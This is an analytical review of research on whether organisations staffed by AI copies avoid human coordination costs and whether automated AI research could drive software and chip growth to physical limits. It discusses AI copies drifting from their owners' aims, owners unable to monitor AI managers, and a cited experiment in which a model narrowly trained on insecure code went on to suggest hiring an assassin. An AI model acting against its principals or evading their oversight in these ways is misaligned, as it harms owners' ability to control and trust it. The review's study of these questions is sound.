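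Research on open-source software has produced contradictory results. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, found that output typically rose with the number of active developers to the power of about 4/3, so doubling the group multiplied output by about 2.5. The pattern held for groups of five to a few hundred developers, but the exponent varied between projects from just under 1 to 3.

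*From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2016) studied 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. The fall seemed steeper where the network of people editing the same files grew faster, as one would expect from Brooks's argument about links.

The second result is probably the better guide to what happens when an organisation adds people. Open-source developers choose when to contribute, and a burst of activity can attract more of them, so output and team size can rise together even if nobody becomes more productive. But neither study assigned people to teams at random, and in some projects with exponents above 1, developers may have helped each other work faster.

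Comparisons between firms have a similar problem, because well-run firms tend to become large. Following the same firms as they reorganise is more informative. *Productivity and Organization in Portuguese Firms* (Caliendo, Mion and colleagues, 2020) did this and found that adding a layer of management raised the quantity a firm produced from given inputs but lowered the revenue it earned from them, because the firm had to cut its prices to sell the extra output. Accounts that record only money would show this as a loss of productivity. Some of the decline in income per dollar of assets among large American and Chinese companies could therefore reflect limited demand rather than difficulty coordinating more people.

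## The view that AI-run organisations escape these costs

Most coordination costs arise because an organisation's members are different people. Copies of one AI model would start out identical, so several writers expect organisations staffed by such copies to outgrow human ones.

### From copied minds to automated firms

An early version of the argument, in Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), concerned software models of individual human brains that could do a person's job and that an employer could copy like any other program. Shulman expected competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members would accept deletion if it served the group's aims.

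Such a group could save a copy at its most alert, start a duplicate of it for each short task and delete the duplicate afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also test training methods on thousands of copies and use the best performer as the starting point for the next round. He described the gain from reusing an alert copy as one-off and the gain from repeated selection as cumulative. He applied the same reasoning to intelligent software in general in a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

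In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI might avoid some of the costs of scale. Bureaucracy and employees' conflicting aims would limit a leading AI project while people ran it, but an AI's parts "need not have individual preferences that diverge" from those of the whole. An AI would also have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) made a stronger claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any work a person can. Large companies can spread fixed costs over more sales and can gain by merging with their suppliers. Suppose one monopolist makes a part for $20 and another turns it into a product at no further cost. At a price of p dollars, 100 − p people will buy the product. If each company sets the price that is most profitable for it,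 the part sells for $60 and the product for $80, and 20 people buy it. A merged company would charge $60, sell to 40 people and make a third more profit than the two companies did separately.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai argues that coordination costs eventually cancel out gains like this in human companies. If every worker were an AGI that served the chief executive's intentions, nearly all the costs caused by differences in values would disappear. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

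The most detailed account is Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would review every code change and handle every negotiation, and a central "mega-Sundar" would absorb what they all learned. Patel puts his confidence in this sketch at 25%, so it is better read as a scenario than as a forecast.

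### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case looks like this:

1. Copies of an AI share the same aims, so they have no reason to shirk, mislead one another or hold out for better terms.
2. Copies can pass on what they know with almost no loss.
3. An organisation can duplicate its best workers, and whole teams, as soon as it has the computing power.
4. Human organisations stop growing mainly because they lack these properties.

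The evidence doesn't establish that coordination costs are what limits the growth of human organisations. Competition and limited demand explain the records of company growth at least as well. Even an AI-run company that coordinated perfectly might stop growing once its market was full, because copying workers doesn't create customers.

A good reply is that a company that has filled its market can enter another. A company with 10% of a market that makes up 1% of the economy has just over three doublings left in that market, but nearly ten in the whole economy. Entering new markets is hard for human companies, partly because their managers can't oversee many unrelated businesses well. If AI copies could run the hundredth business as well as the first, demand in any single market would limit the company's growth much less. Patel asks why such a company would pay another firm's mark-up when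 it could copy the necessary workers itself.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued, in the discussion under his essay *AGIs as collectives* (2020), that AGIs would differ so much in intelligence that differences in coordination costs would be minor by comparison. The growth model used earlier partly supports this. With a scale exponent of 0.9, tripling output at every size without raising upkeep would add about 16 doublings before growth stopped. So very capable AIs could build very large organisations even if they coordinated no better than people, at least until they met equally capable rivals.

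### Whether copies keep the same aims

Copies with identical weights start with identical dispositions, but they don't necessarily want the same outcome. Two identical selfish people would both want the last seat on a train. Whether copies share aims therefore depends on what the original wants. Shulman discusses a mind that cares only about its own future selves and makes two copies of itself. It would want the copies to care about each other, but it might have to retrain them before they did.

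Aims may also drift as copies do different work. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied to Shulman that when parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and that finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. He noted that families and firms share values much more than nations do.

To keep copies' aims from diverging, Shulman proposed replacing each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state. This also discards whatever the copy learned on the job, unless it can pass that knowledge on in some other form. Resetting copies less often therefore preserves more experience but increases the risk that their aims will diverge.

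The size of the risk probably depends on how the copies specialise. A company can give copies with the same weights different instructions and documents, which it can inspect and clear. It can also train a version further for a particular job, but this changes the weights, so the specialised versions are no longer exact copies. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code. The model then also gave harmful advice on other subjects, including a suggestion to hire an assassin to solve trouble with a spouse. The result shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, although insecure code is an unusual thing to train for and ordinary specialisation may have no such effect.

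Dai thinks AGI has an advantage here over simulated people. A company that picked the best human mind for each job would have many minds with different values, whereas copies of one AGI could specialise and "probably" stay aligned with the whole. Hanson objects that the mind that does best on average may do much worse at each job than the best mind for that job. Patel answers that a company can spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, so it can afford to give every copy expertise in many fields. He still expects a lot of specialisation in complex skills, where Hanson's objection would apply.

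Training copies as a group is also difficult. Ngo points out that an agent starting to learn a new skill may disrupt the others' work and lower the group's reward, so the agent learns to stop trying. This makes it hard to tell which member deserves credit for a joint result and to correct a group whose aims have gone wrong.

AI-run organisations could still grow exponentially for longer than human ones even if AI copies drift somewhat from the organisation's aims. The copies would only have to stay closer to those aims than employees do, because in Williamson's model of hierarchy even a small improvement at each handover allows many more doublings.

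### Whether copies can pass on everything they learn

People have to put their knowledge into words, which listeners then have to interpret. Patel expects AI copies to exchange the internal numerical representations they compute with, and to merge what they learn through summaries, shared representations or direct changes to the weights. He predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

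Reading a message takes compute even when communication is exact. If 1,000 copies of a model each write a page a day and every copy reads every page, they read a million pages a day in total. With 2,000 copies the total is four million, which is the same quadratic growth that underlies Brooks's law. A central model could avoid this by reading each page once and passing on the lessons in a new set of weights, because its reading would grow only in proportion to the number of copies. Patel's scheme therefore depends heavily on this merging, since exact communication alone would not prevent the quadratic growth.

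Merging is also the least certain part of the scheme. Hanson warned that there may be no easy way to combine minds that have adapted to different tasks into one mind with all their adaptations. Patel gives reasons to expect better methods than averaging the copies' changes, but does not show that one works at the scale of a company. He also mentions that limited communication may have a benefit, because having to fit a message into a few words can force the sender to work out what matters.

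### Copying workers, teams and companies

The claim about duplication is the easiest to accept. A company that can run one trained AI engineer can run a second without recruiting or teaching anyone. Patel adds that it could copy a whole team that already works well together, and assign a thousand copies to different projects. Copied managers would have the experience of the originals, which would remove Penrose's limit on how fast an organisation can grow, but not any limit on its size.

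Some companies are persistently much more efficient than others, yet their methods rarely take over whole industries. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and statistics, attributes this to companies' inability to copy themselves. Evolution requires things that vary, face selection and replicate. Companies vary and go bankrupt, but they can't replicate, because they consist of people. A new company started by a large one may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful. Even an existing company may fail to reproduce its own culture as its staff changes, which Branwen suggests is one reason companies become sluggish with age.

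Human companies copy themselves to some extent. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes how Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out samples. A chain can open another shop because it has turned most of the manager's decisions into procedures. It can't do the same with the judgement of an exceptional engineer or chief executive. If AI made that judgement copyable, companies could replicate much more of what makes them successful.

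However, evolution also needs variation, which perfect copies don't provide. An organisation staffed by one model would have to create differences deliberately. Patel suggests it could let departments try different methods and give more computing power to those that did best. Replication can also help competitors. A rival that obtained the weights and the data could reproduce much of the company, so Patel expects intellectual property to become the main thing a company has to protect.

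### The exchange between Shah and Dai

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, told Dai that an important difficulty would remain even if copies kept the same aims. When he had worked in large companies, his aims had not conflicted with the company's, but its plan was too large and complex to understand easily. Explaining all of it to everyone could take a lot of effort even if they all wanted it to succeed.

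Dai was thinking of a different information problem, in which a buyer won't truthfully tell a monopolist the most they would pay because the monopolist would then charge that amount. AI copies with the same values could ask each other and get a truthful answer. Dai expected the cost of moving information between copies to be much smaller than the costs of conflicting values.

For the costs that remained, Dai turned to an idea from Hanson's *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*. Hanson compares a dozen independent companies with a single company that has a dozen divisions. Each division has its own accounts, and its manager's pay depends on its results, as a chief executive's would. The head of the whole company steps in only in the rare cases where coordinating the divisions adds value. For most purposes, the company has no overall plan that anyone would need to understand.

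Twelve divisions that work like twelve separate companies produce twelve times as much as one, which gives a scale exponent of 1. In the growth model, coordination costs then set no ceiling. But this arrangement works only if the divisions can do most of their work independently. If every product depends on all twelve, Shah's problem comes back.

Human companies could try this already, and Hanson wonders why they don't. Perhaps they can't, because investors can't monitor a division as well as an independent company, or because a division's manager can't get the same respect from outsiders. The economist Arnold Kling suggested that a decentralised company also can't effectively control the risks each unit takes, as happened at the insurer AIG. Hanson finds it more plausible that chief executives won't leave divisions alone, because looking busy helps to justify their status and pay. If he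 is right, an AI chief executive with no interest in status could adopt a structure that people resist. But if the obstacle is monitoring or risk, replacing the chief executive won't remove it.

Shah also argued that a company's divisions survive or fail together, so the company learns less than a market does from seeing which firms fail. Dai replied that each division could keep its own profit-and-loss accounts, and the company could close any division whose losses exceeded its value to the rest. Shah had been assuming that each division would become the only supplier in its field, so the company would have no replacement for it, but he wasn't sure this would happen.

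By the end Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims are the larger cost. Dai was still somewhat unsure, because Hanson had written that even people with identical values can coordinate badly. Shah and Dai were relying on experience and theory, not measurements. The shouting experiment by Latané and colleagues slightly supports Shah's original worry, since its groups lost more output to poor timing and interference than to reduced effort.

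Shah and Dai did agree that AI systems trained separately for different jobs might not share aims, so principal–agent problems could appear between them. The argument is therefore stronger for an organisation that runs on copies of a single general model than for one that combines specialised systems from several developers.

### Why internal plans need an outside test

A company can plan faster than a market can adjust, but it still has to find out whether its plans are any good. Branwen describes this as learning at two speeds. People and software inside the company learn quickly from targets and forecasts, which may be wrong. Bankruptcy is a slow test that doesn't depend on the company's own beliefs, but it gives only one yes-or-no result for what may be billions of decisions and doesn't show which ones were mistakes.

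Copies of one model need the outside test at least as much as people do. They may report honestly to each other and still all be wrong about what customers want, in which case a thousand of them would give the same wrong answer. Patel accepts that a company that grows too large may lose touch with the market, so he doesn't think a single giant firm is inevitable.

The test weakens as an organisation absorbs its suppliers and competitors. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the economist Ludwig von Mises, who argued against socialist planning that without private ownership of capital goods, those goods would have no genuine market prices. The divisions of a very large AI-run company could charge each other for their work, but the company would increasingly have to estimate the prices itself. This limit would probably take effect late. An organisation that grew from 0.1% to 10% of the economy would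 double more than six times and still have outside companies to compare itself with in most markets.

If an AI-run organisation has outside owners, the principal–agent problem returns between the owners and the AI managers. Patel expects this problem to get worse, because the managers would know almost everything about the company and the shareholders almost nothing. Even if copies of an AI share the same aims, those aims may differ from the owners'. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI to writing a contract, because neither the developer nor the employer can specify the right behaviour for every situation. A mismatch in aims wouldn't necessarily slow the organisation's growth, but owners who couldn't tell how it was spending their money might stop letting it reinvest.

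### Larger firms or better markets

Patel uses Coase's theory to predict larger firms, but the theory implies that easier coordination enlarges firms only if it helps them more than it helps markets. AI agents could also find suppliers, compare prices and negotiate contracts, and Hadfield and Koh expect them to make market trading substantially easier.

Klein and Wieczorek argue in *The Headless Firm* (2026) that in some industries the market will gain more. They imagine companies that buy most of their work from specialised AI agents through a shared protocol, a standard way for software to exchange requests and results. Adding an agent to a group of a hundred would require a hundred new connections if every pair needed a custom one, but only one with a shared protocol.

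The company would still have to check the agents' work. Klein and Wieczorek assume that checking continues to take little effort when the company can reuse the same tests for many tasks. But when the agents' results must be consistent with one another, the effort can grow with the square of the number of agents on a task. The arrangement should therefore suit research or drafting better than settling payments, where all the records must match.

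Klein and Wieczorek expect AI to enlarge firms where knowledge is stable, as in logistics and manufacturing, and to break them up into small specialists where it changes quickly, as in law, medicine and software. They also predict that a few huge coordinating companies will exist alongside these specialists. A specialist in legal research can spread the cost of keeping up with new rules over hundreds of clients, while an integrated company must pay to keep up in every field it works in. This argument seems weaker for an AI-run company with hundreds of divisions, which could update one specialist and copy it into all of them. An outside specialist would still have some advantages, such as data from many clients and the pressure of knowing that dissatisfied customers can quickly switch to someone else. Klein and Wieczorek offer anecdotes as early evidence but no systematic test, and they founded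 a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will make firms larger and more centralised. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner can gather all the knowledge scattered among people on the spot. In their model, if local managers' knowledge can't be transferred, it is best for the managers to own the equipment they use, because ownership gives them more reason to invest effort. AI weakens the case for local ownership by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can hold, and by increasing how much information headquarters can process.

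For a company with N similar local units, of which headquarters can process K, they show that central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

Here λ is how many times more valuable a manager's investment becomes when headquarters directs the units together, and α is the fraction of its value that the manager could obtain without headquarters. With 100 units and an α of 0.2, the condition requires coordination to make investments twelve times as valuable if headquarters can process ten units, and 1.2 times as valuable if it can process all 100. Central ownership may also be better below these thresholds, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

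The formula includes the number of units but not how they affect each other. If a company doubles its number of units, K has to double to keep up. A headquarters that considered how every unit affects every other would then have about four times as much to process, so its capacity might fall behind even if computing power kept getting cheaper. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also assume that λ stays the same however many units headquarters coordinates, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

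Their evidence comes from human companies' use of information technology. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and firms that invested heavily in IT grew larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. This fits their prediction, but some of the concentration came from companies buying each other, which isn't compounding growth. The evidence is also only indirect for companies managed by AIs.

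The two papers agree more than their predictions suggest. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions can have an advantage in times of turbulence and innovation, the conditions in which Klein and Wieczorek expect firms to break up. They disagree mostly about how well a central AI could handle new and rare situations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect central AI to improve until local knowledge matters in only a small share of the economy.

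Whether firms or markets gain more from AI has much more effect on how long a single AI-run organisation could grow than on growth in the number of AI copies. A thousand small companies that each hire an AI lawyer need about as much computing power as a thousand departments of one giant company that each use one. If markets gain more than firms do, the AI industry could keep doubling for a long time without any of its customers becoming unusually large.

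## The view that automated research keeps growth going until physical limits

An AI-run organisation that only copies its workers can grow no faster than its supply of chips. If its AIs can do AI research, it can also grow by improving their software so that the same chips do more work. Several researchers argue that each improvement could help produce the next, and that growth could continue until the software, and perhaps the chips too, come close to physical limits.

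### The software feedback loop

AI software includes the methods and data that developers use to train a model and the code that helps it carry out tasks. In the software feedback loop, AI researchers improve this software, the better software lets the same hardware do more research, and that research improves the software again. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI took over all of this research and the amount of hardware never changed.

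Their example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. Later doublings take more papers because the easiest discoveries come first. The table continues the example for five doublings, with the number of papers needed either tripling or rising by half each time.

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, if tripling | Months taken | Papers needed, if rising by half | Months taken |
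|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 5th | 16 | 162 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first five doublings take 26 months and the sixth takes another 15. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the first five take about six months and all later doublings together take about two more. Taken literally, this second calculation implies that efficiency becomes infinite at the end of month eight.

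Research gets harder for both AI systems and human organisations. But the number of automated researchers doubles each time, so growth speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

The returns to research, r, express this as a single number: how many times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose each doubling takes m times as much work as the last. After the first few doublings, the total work done also grows about m-fold each time, which makes r equal to 1/log₂(m). Twice as many researchers do the work, so each doubling takes m/2 times as long as the last, or

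2^(1/r − 1).

When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. With an r of 0.7, for example, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Tripling the papers corresponds to an r of 0.63, and increasing them by half corresponds to an r of 1.71.

The example assumes that two researchers always achieve twice as much as one. In practice they may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. If doubling the researchers speeds up research by only 2^p, where p is less than 1, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. A low p makes the doublings change length more gradually, but the threshold stays at r = 1. (The economist Philip Trammell argues for a stricter parallelisation limit, a maximum amount of research effort that is useful at any one time.)

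### Estimating r from human research

AI has not yet taken over all AI research, so estimates of r come from research by people. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β.

A is the efficiency of the software, I is the research input and θ is a constant. A λ below 1 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns to research are r = λ/β. If efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if efficiency has grown by 30% a year while research input grew by 20%, r is 1.5.

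Once AIs do the research on fixed hardware, I rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is larger than β, so the threshold is again r = 1.

Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho did this work, published central estimates for several fields.

| Field | r | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program (Stockfish) | 0.83 | Detailed record of improvements and tests |
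| Linear programming | 1.1 | One average growth rate |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | One average growth rate |
| Game-playing AI (amount of practice needed) | 1.6 | One average growth rate |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | One average growth rate |
| Whole US economy | about 0.25 | Long-run productivity data |

Four of the five software estimates are above 1, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts most weight on the exception, chess, which is the only software field with frequent measurements. The standard error for chess is 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1. For the other software fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years and a count of people who had published relevant papers. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI concludes that the data are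 consistent with a software-only explosion but are not strong evidence for one.

Counting research input is probably the hardest part. Erdil and colleagues point out that the number of people working on the best chess programs can grow much faster than the number working on game-playing programs in general, and it isn't obvious which number to use. In many cases, none of the inputs they tried explained the pace of progress significantly better than assuming research effort had no effect.

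The image-recognition figure measures the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Hardware also improved throughout the period, which may have made software research easier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress may come from better data and from a few innovations that help more when developers train larger models. If so, past growth overstates what research could achieve on fixed hardware.

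### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates are mostly somewhat higher but no more certain. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate r at about 1.9 for language models, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2, and about 1.3 for image recognition. They describe the measures of both research input and output as very imperfect.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

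Using a single r for the returns to research treats many weak researchers as equal to a few brilliant ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption and separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. Growth speeds up on fixed hardware only if the returns to research are above 1 for both.

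The returns for efficiency come out at 1.07, because efficiency has recently multiplied by about 2.5 a year while the number of researchers multiplied by about 2.4. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, counting only the part of their growth that came from better software. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This gives returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.6 to 8.2. Horizons have since grown faster than he assumed, which would raise this figure but not the returns for efficiency, the more likely bottleneck.

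Both returns are above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, partly because the model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

### How long the loop could run

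The value of r indicates whether growth speeds up at first, but not how many doublings follow. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden try to estimate that number in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, and then gets no more computing power. They simulate its progress many times with inputs drawn from these ranges.

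| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude to the limits of software | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the benefit of doubling parallel research | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The company has 900 times as much research labour as before, but software progress speeds up only eightfold at the median, because the AIs partly duplicate each other's work and have to share the computing power for experiments. Surveys of AI researchers pointed to speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure because less capable AIs would probably have made the easiest improvements already.

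They reach their median r of 1.2 by adjusting Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper, then raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They reduce it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy discoveries that came each time hardware got bigger. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for returns falling as software improves.

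Each step is reasonable, but most rest on rough judgements, and some change the estimate by more than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold. Without the initial doubling, for example, the estimate would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

Davidson and Houlden conclude that there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten will. They define a year of progress by the recent rate, at which effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows about tenfold a year. Three years of progress is therefore about ten doublings, and ten years is about 33. The results barely change if a company has to use some of its gains to shorten its training runs.

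In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit of software, so growth slows well before the limit. The next table shows how many doublings would take less than three months, the assumed doubling time before automation, at a company whose software can double 40 more times. It uses the model's equations with the median values for the initial speed-up and p. The model's software doublings include gains in capability as well as efficiency, so each is a smaller step than a doubling of effective compute.

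| r at the start | Doublings faster than one every three months | Time they take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 6 months |
| 0.9 | 20 | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 28 | 19 months |
| 3.6 | all 40 | 3.4 months |

With r at 1.2, the first doubling takes about 11 days and the eighth about 10. After that, doublings take longer because r has fallen below 1. The feedback loop makes progress only about 15% faster than it was at the start, so nearly all of the speed comes from the initial switch to AI researchers. The threshold at 1 therefore matters less than it seems to. With r at 0.9, growth slows from the first doubling, but software still doubles 20 times in under a year and a half.

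The highest r gives the most doublings and the shortest growth phase. At that value, the company improves its software so quickly that it runs out of possible improvements in a little over three months. A faster start also shortens the growth phase. With r at 1.2, an initial speed-up of 32 times instead of 8 would produce the same 28 doublings in less than five months, while a speed-up of 2 times would spread them over about six years.

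The 3.6 case is hard to take literally, since its shortest doublings last about 12 hours. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that effective compute could conceivably double in about a day at the fastest. Training a leading model currently takes around three months.

### The distance to physical limits

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much room there is for better software, better chips and more chips. An order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings.

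| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | 40 |
| Better chip technology | about 6 | 20 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 17 |
| Still more chips, using all the sun's energy | about 9 | 30 |

Software and chip technology together allow about 60 doublings of effective compute, and adding chip production on Earth brings the total to 76. Amazon's sales doubled only about ten times in its fastest 19 years, although sales are a different measure from effective compute.

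Forethought bases its software estimate on a comparison with human learning. A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 calculations in 30 years, while Forethought assumes that training an AI of similar ability will take 10^29. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore cut the computation needed by five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another four to ten because AI could learn more efficiently than people do. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

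Other papers from the same organisation give slightly different figures. Davidson and Houlden assume a training run of 10^28 calculations, which puts AI only four orders of magnitude behind the brain and lowers the midpoint to 11 orders of magnitude. The summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives about 13, but in the body of the paper Davidson and colleagues count five to match the brain and seven beyond it, which makes 12. They don't explain the extra order of magnitude in the summary, so 12 is the better figure. These differences are far smaller than the uncertainty in each estimate.

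The improvements beyond the brain are the most speculative part. Davidson and Houlden multiply guesses about seven possible gains. The largest, a factor of 10 to 100,000, would come from learning from more data than anyone could take in during a lifetime. This guess assumes that a rule developers found for language models also applies to the brain. Most of the rest would come from better data, better learning algorithms and freedom from the brain's physical constraints. The high guesses multiply to about 14 orders of magnitude, which they cut to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

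Their list also includes coordination. They guess that AIs able to share their internal states instead of talking might gain a factor of 3 to 10, which is only about two or three of the 40 doublings. If the guess is roughly right, being easier to coordinate than people would add little to how far AI software can improve, even if it greatly affected the size of organisations.

Physics sets a firmer limit for chips. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, and Forethought assumes that each calculation erases about ten bits. A perfect chip could then do about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, compared with 10^13 today. That leaves a little over six orders of magnitude of possible improvement. Today's kind of chip could improve only about 200-fold, or between seven and eight doublings. Computers that avoid erasing information might go beyond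 Landauer's limit.

The estimate for chip production depends on energy. AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks that share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. Multiplying the two gives a 300,000-fold increase in chip production. This is a physical limit, and a society could easily decide not to cover that much land with solar panels.

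Growth through chips would be slower at first than growth through software. A new chip design takes many months to reach large numbers of data centres, and a new chip factory takes years to build. However, Davidson and colleagues think growth through chips is more likely to speed up eventually. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation, they estimate the chance of growth speeding up at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% once robots also build the factories. Doubling the number of robots that can build more robots and factories doubles their output, and any improvement in the robots adds to that.

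In one of their scenarios, software progresses rapidly for about three orders of magnitude, or ten doublings, and then growth continues more slowly for years while companies build better chips and more factories. An observer might think that growth had ended after the rapid phase, even though most of the 76 possible doublings were still to come. All 76 would take 19 years at one every three months, or 11 weeks at one a day.

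### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks nobody has given good reasons to expect growth like this. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he accepts that AI might approach human intelligence. But he argues that we would need unusually strong evidence to believe it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate over many orders of magnitude, and he thinks the evidence points the other way.

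Much of his case is that discoveries are getting harder. For every billion dollars of research, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind this fell by a factor of 18. He argues that replacing human researchers with AIs wouldn't help, because the easy discoveries would still be gone.

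But r already accounts for this. Growth can speed up while research gets harder, as long as each doubling takes less than twice the work of the last. Chips are an example of high returns. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending, although they think this may be somewhat too high. Productivity fell 18-fold, which is only about four halvings, while the number of transistors doubled more than 20 times. The drug figures are more worrying for anyone who expects AI research to become like research in other fields.

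Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process and the rest stays the same speed, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. A few tasks that stay slow could therefore stall the feedback loop, even if r is high. Tadepalli's capability condition is meant to measure whether automation is advancing fast enough to prevent this.

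Davidson has co-written a reply to critics of the hypothesis. It distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that makes less demanding claims about growth. The reply argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also uses a mathematical model and evidence from machine learning to argue that even the strong version's growth assumptions are plausible.

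Growth can continue for many doublings without continuing to accelerate. In Davidson and Houlden's model, even a company with r slightly below 1 can improve its software enormously before progress returns to its old pace. This is a better answer to Thorstad's doubts about acceleration than to his doubts about how long rapid growth would last.

He cites a 1960 model that was fitted to the growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead. The record of AI software is also short compared with the forecasts that depend on it. At Epoch AI's estimated rates, efficiency doubled about 13 times in image recognition between 2012 and 2022, and about 16 times in language models between 2012 and 2023. Those records make another ten doublings quite believable, but they provide little evidence about whether r would still be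 close to 1 after thirty.

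## The view that groups of AIs have coordination limits of their own

The automated firm and the software feedback loop both depend on a company finding good uses for ever more copies of an AI. Copies of the same AI may have no reason to shirk or mislead each other, but they can still duplicate each other's work, wait for each other's results and share the same blind spots. Two models from 2026 show how such limits would affect growth, one in the size of firms and the other in the speed of research.

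### The best size for a firm

Imas and colleagues give every worker, human or AI, a set of task skills and a separate ability to coordinate, y. In their worked example, a firm with m workers produces this much per worker:

L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y × 1/(1+m).

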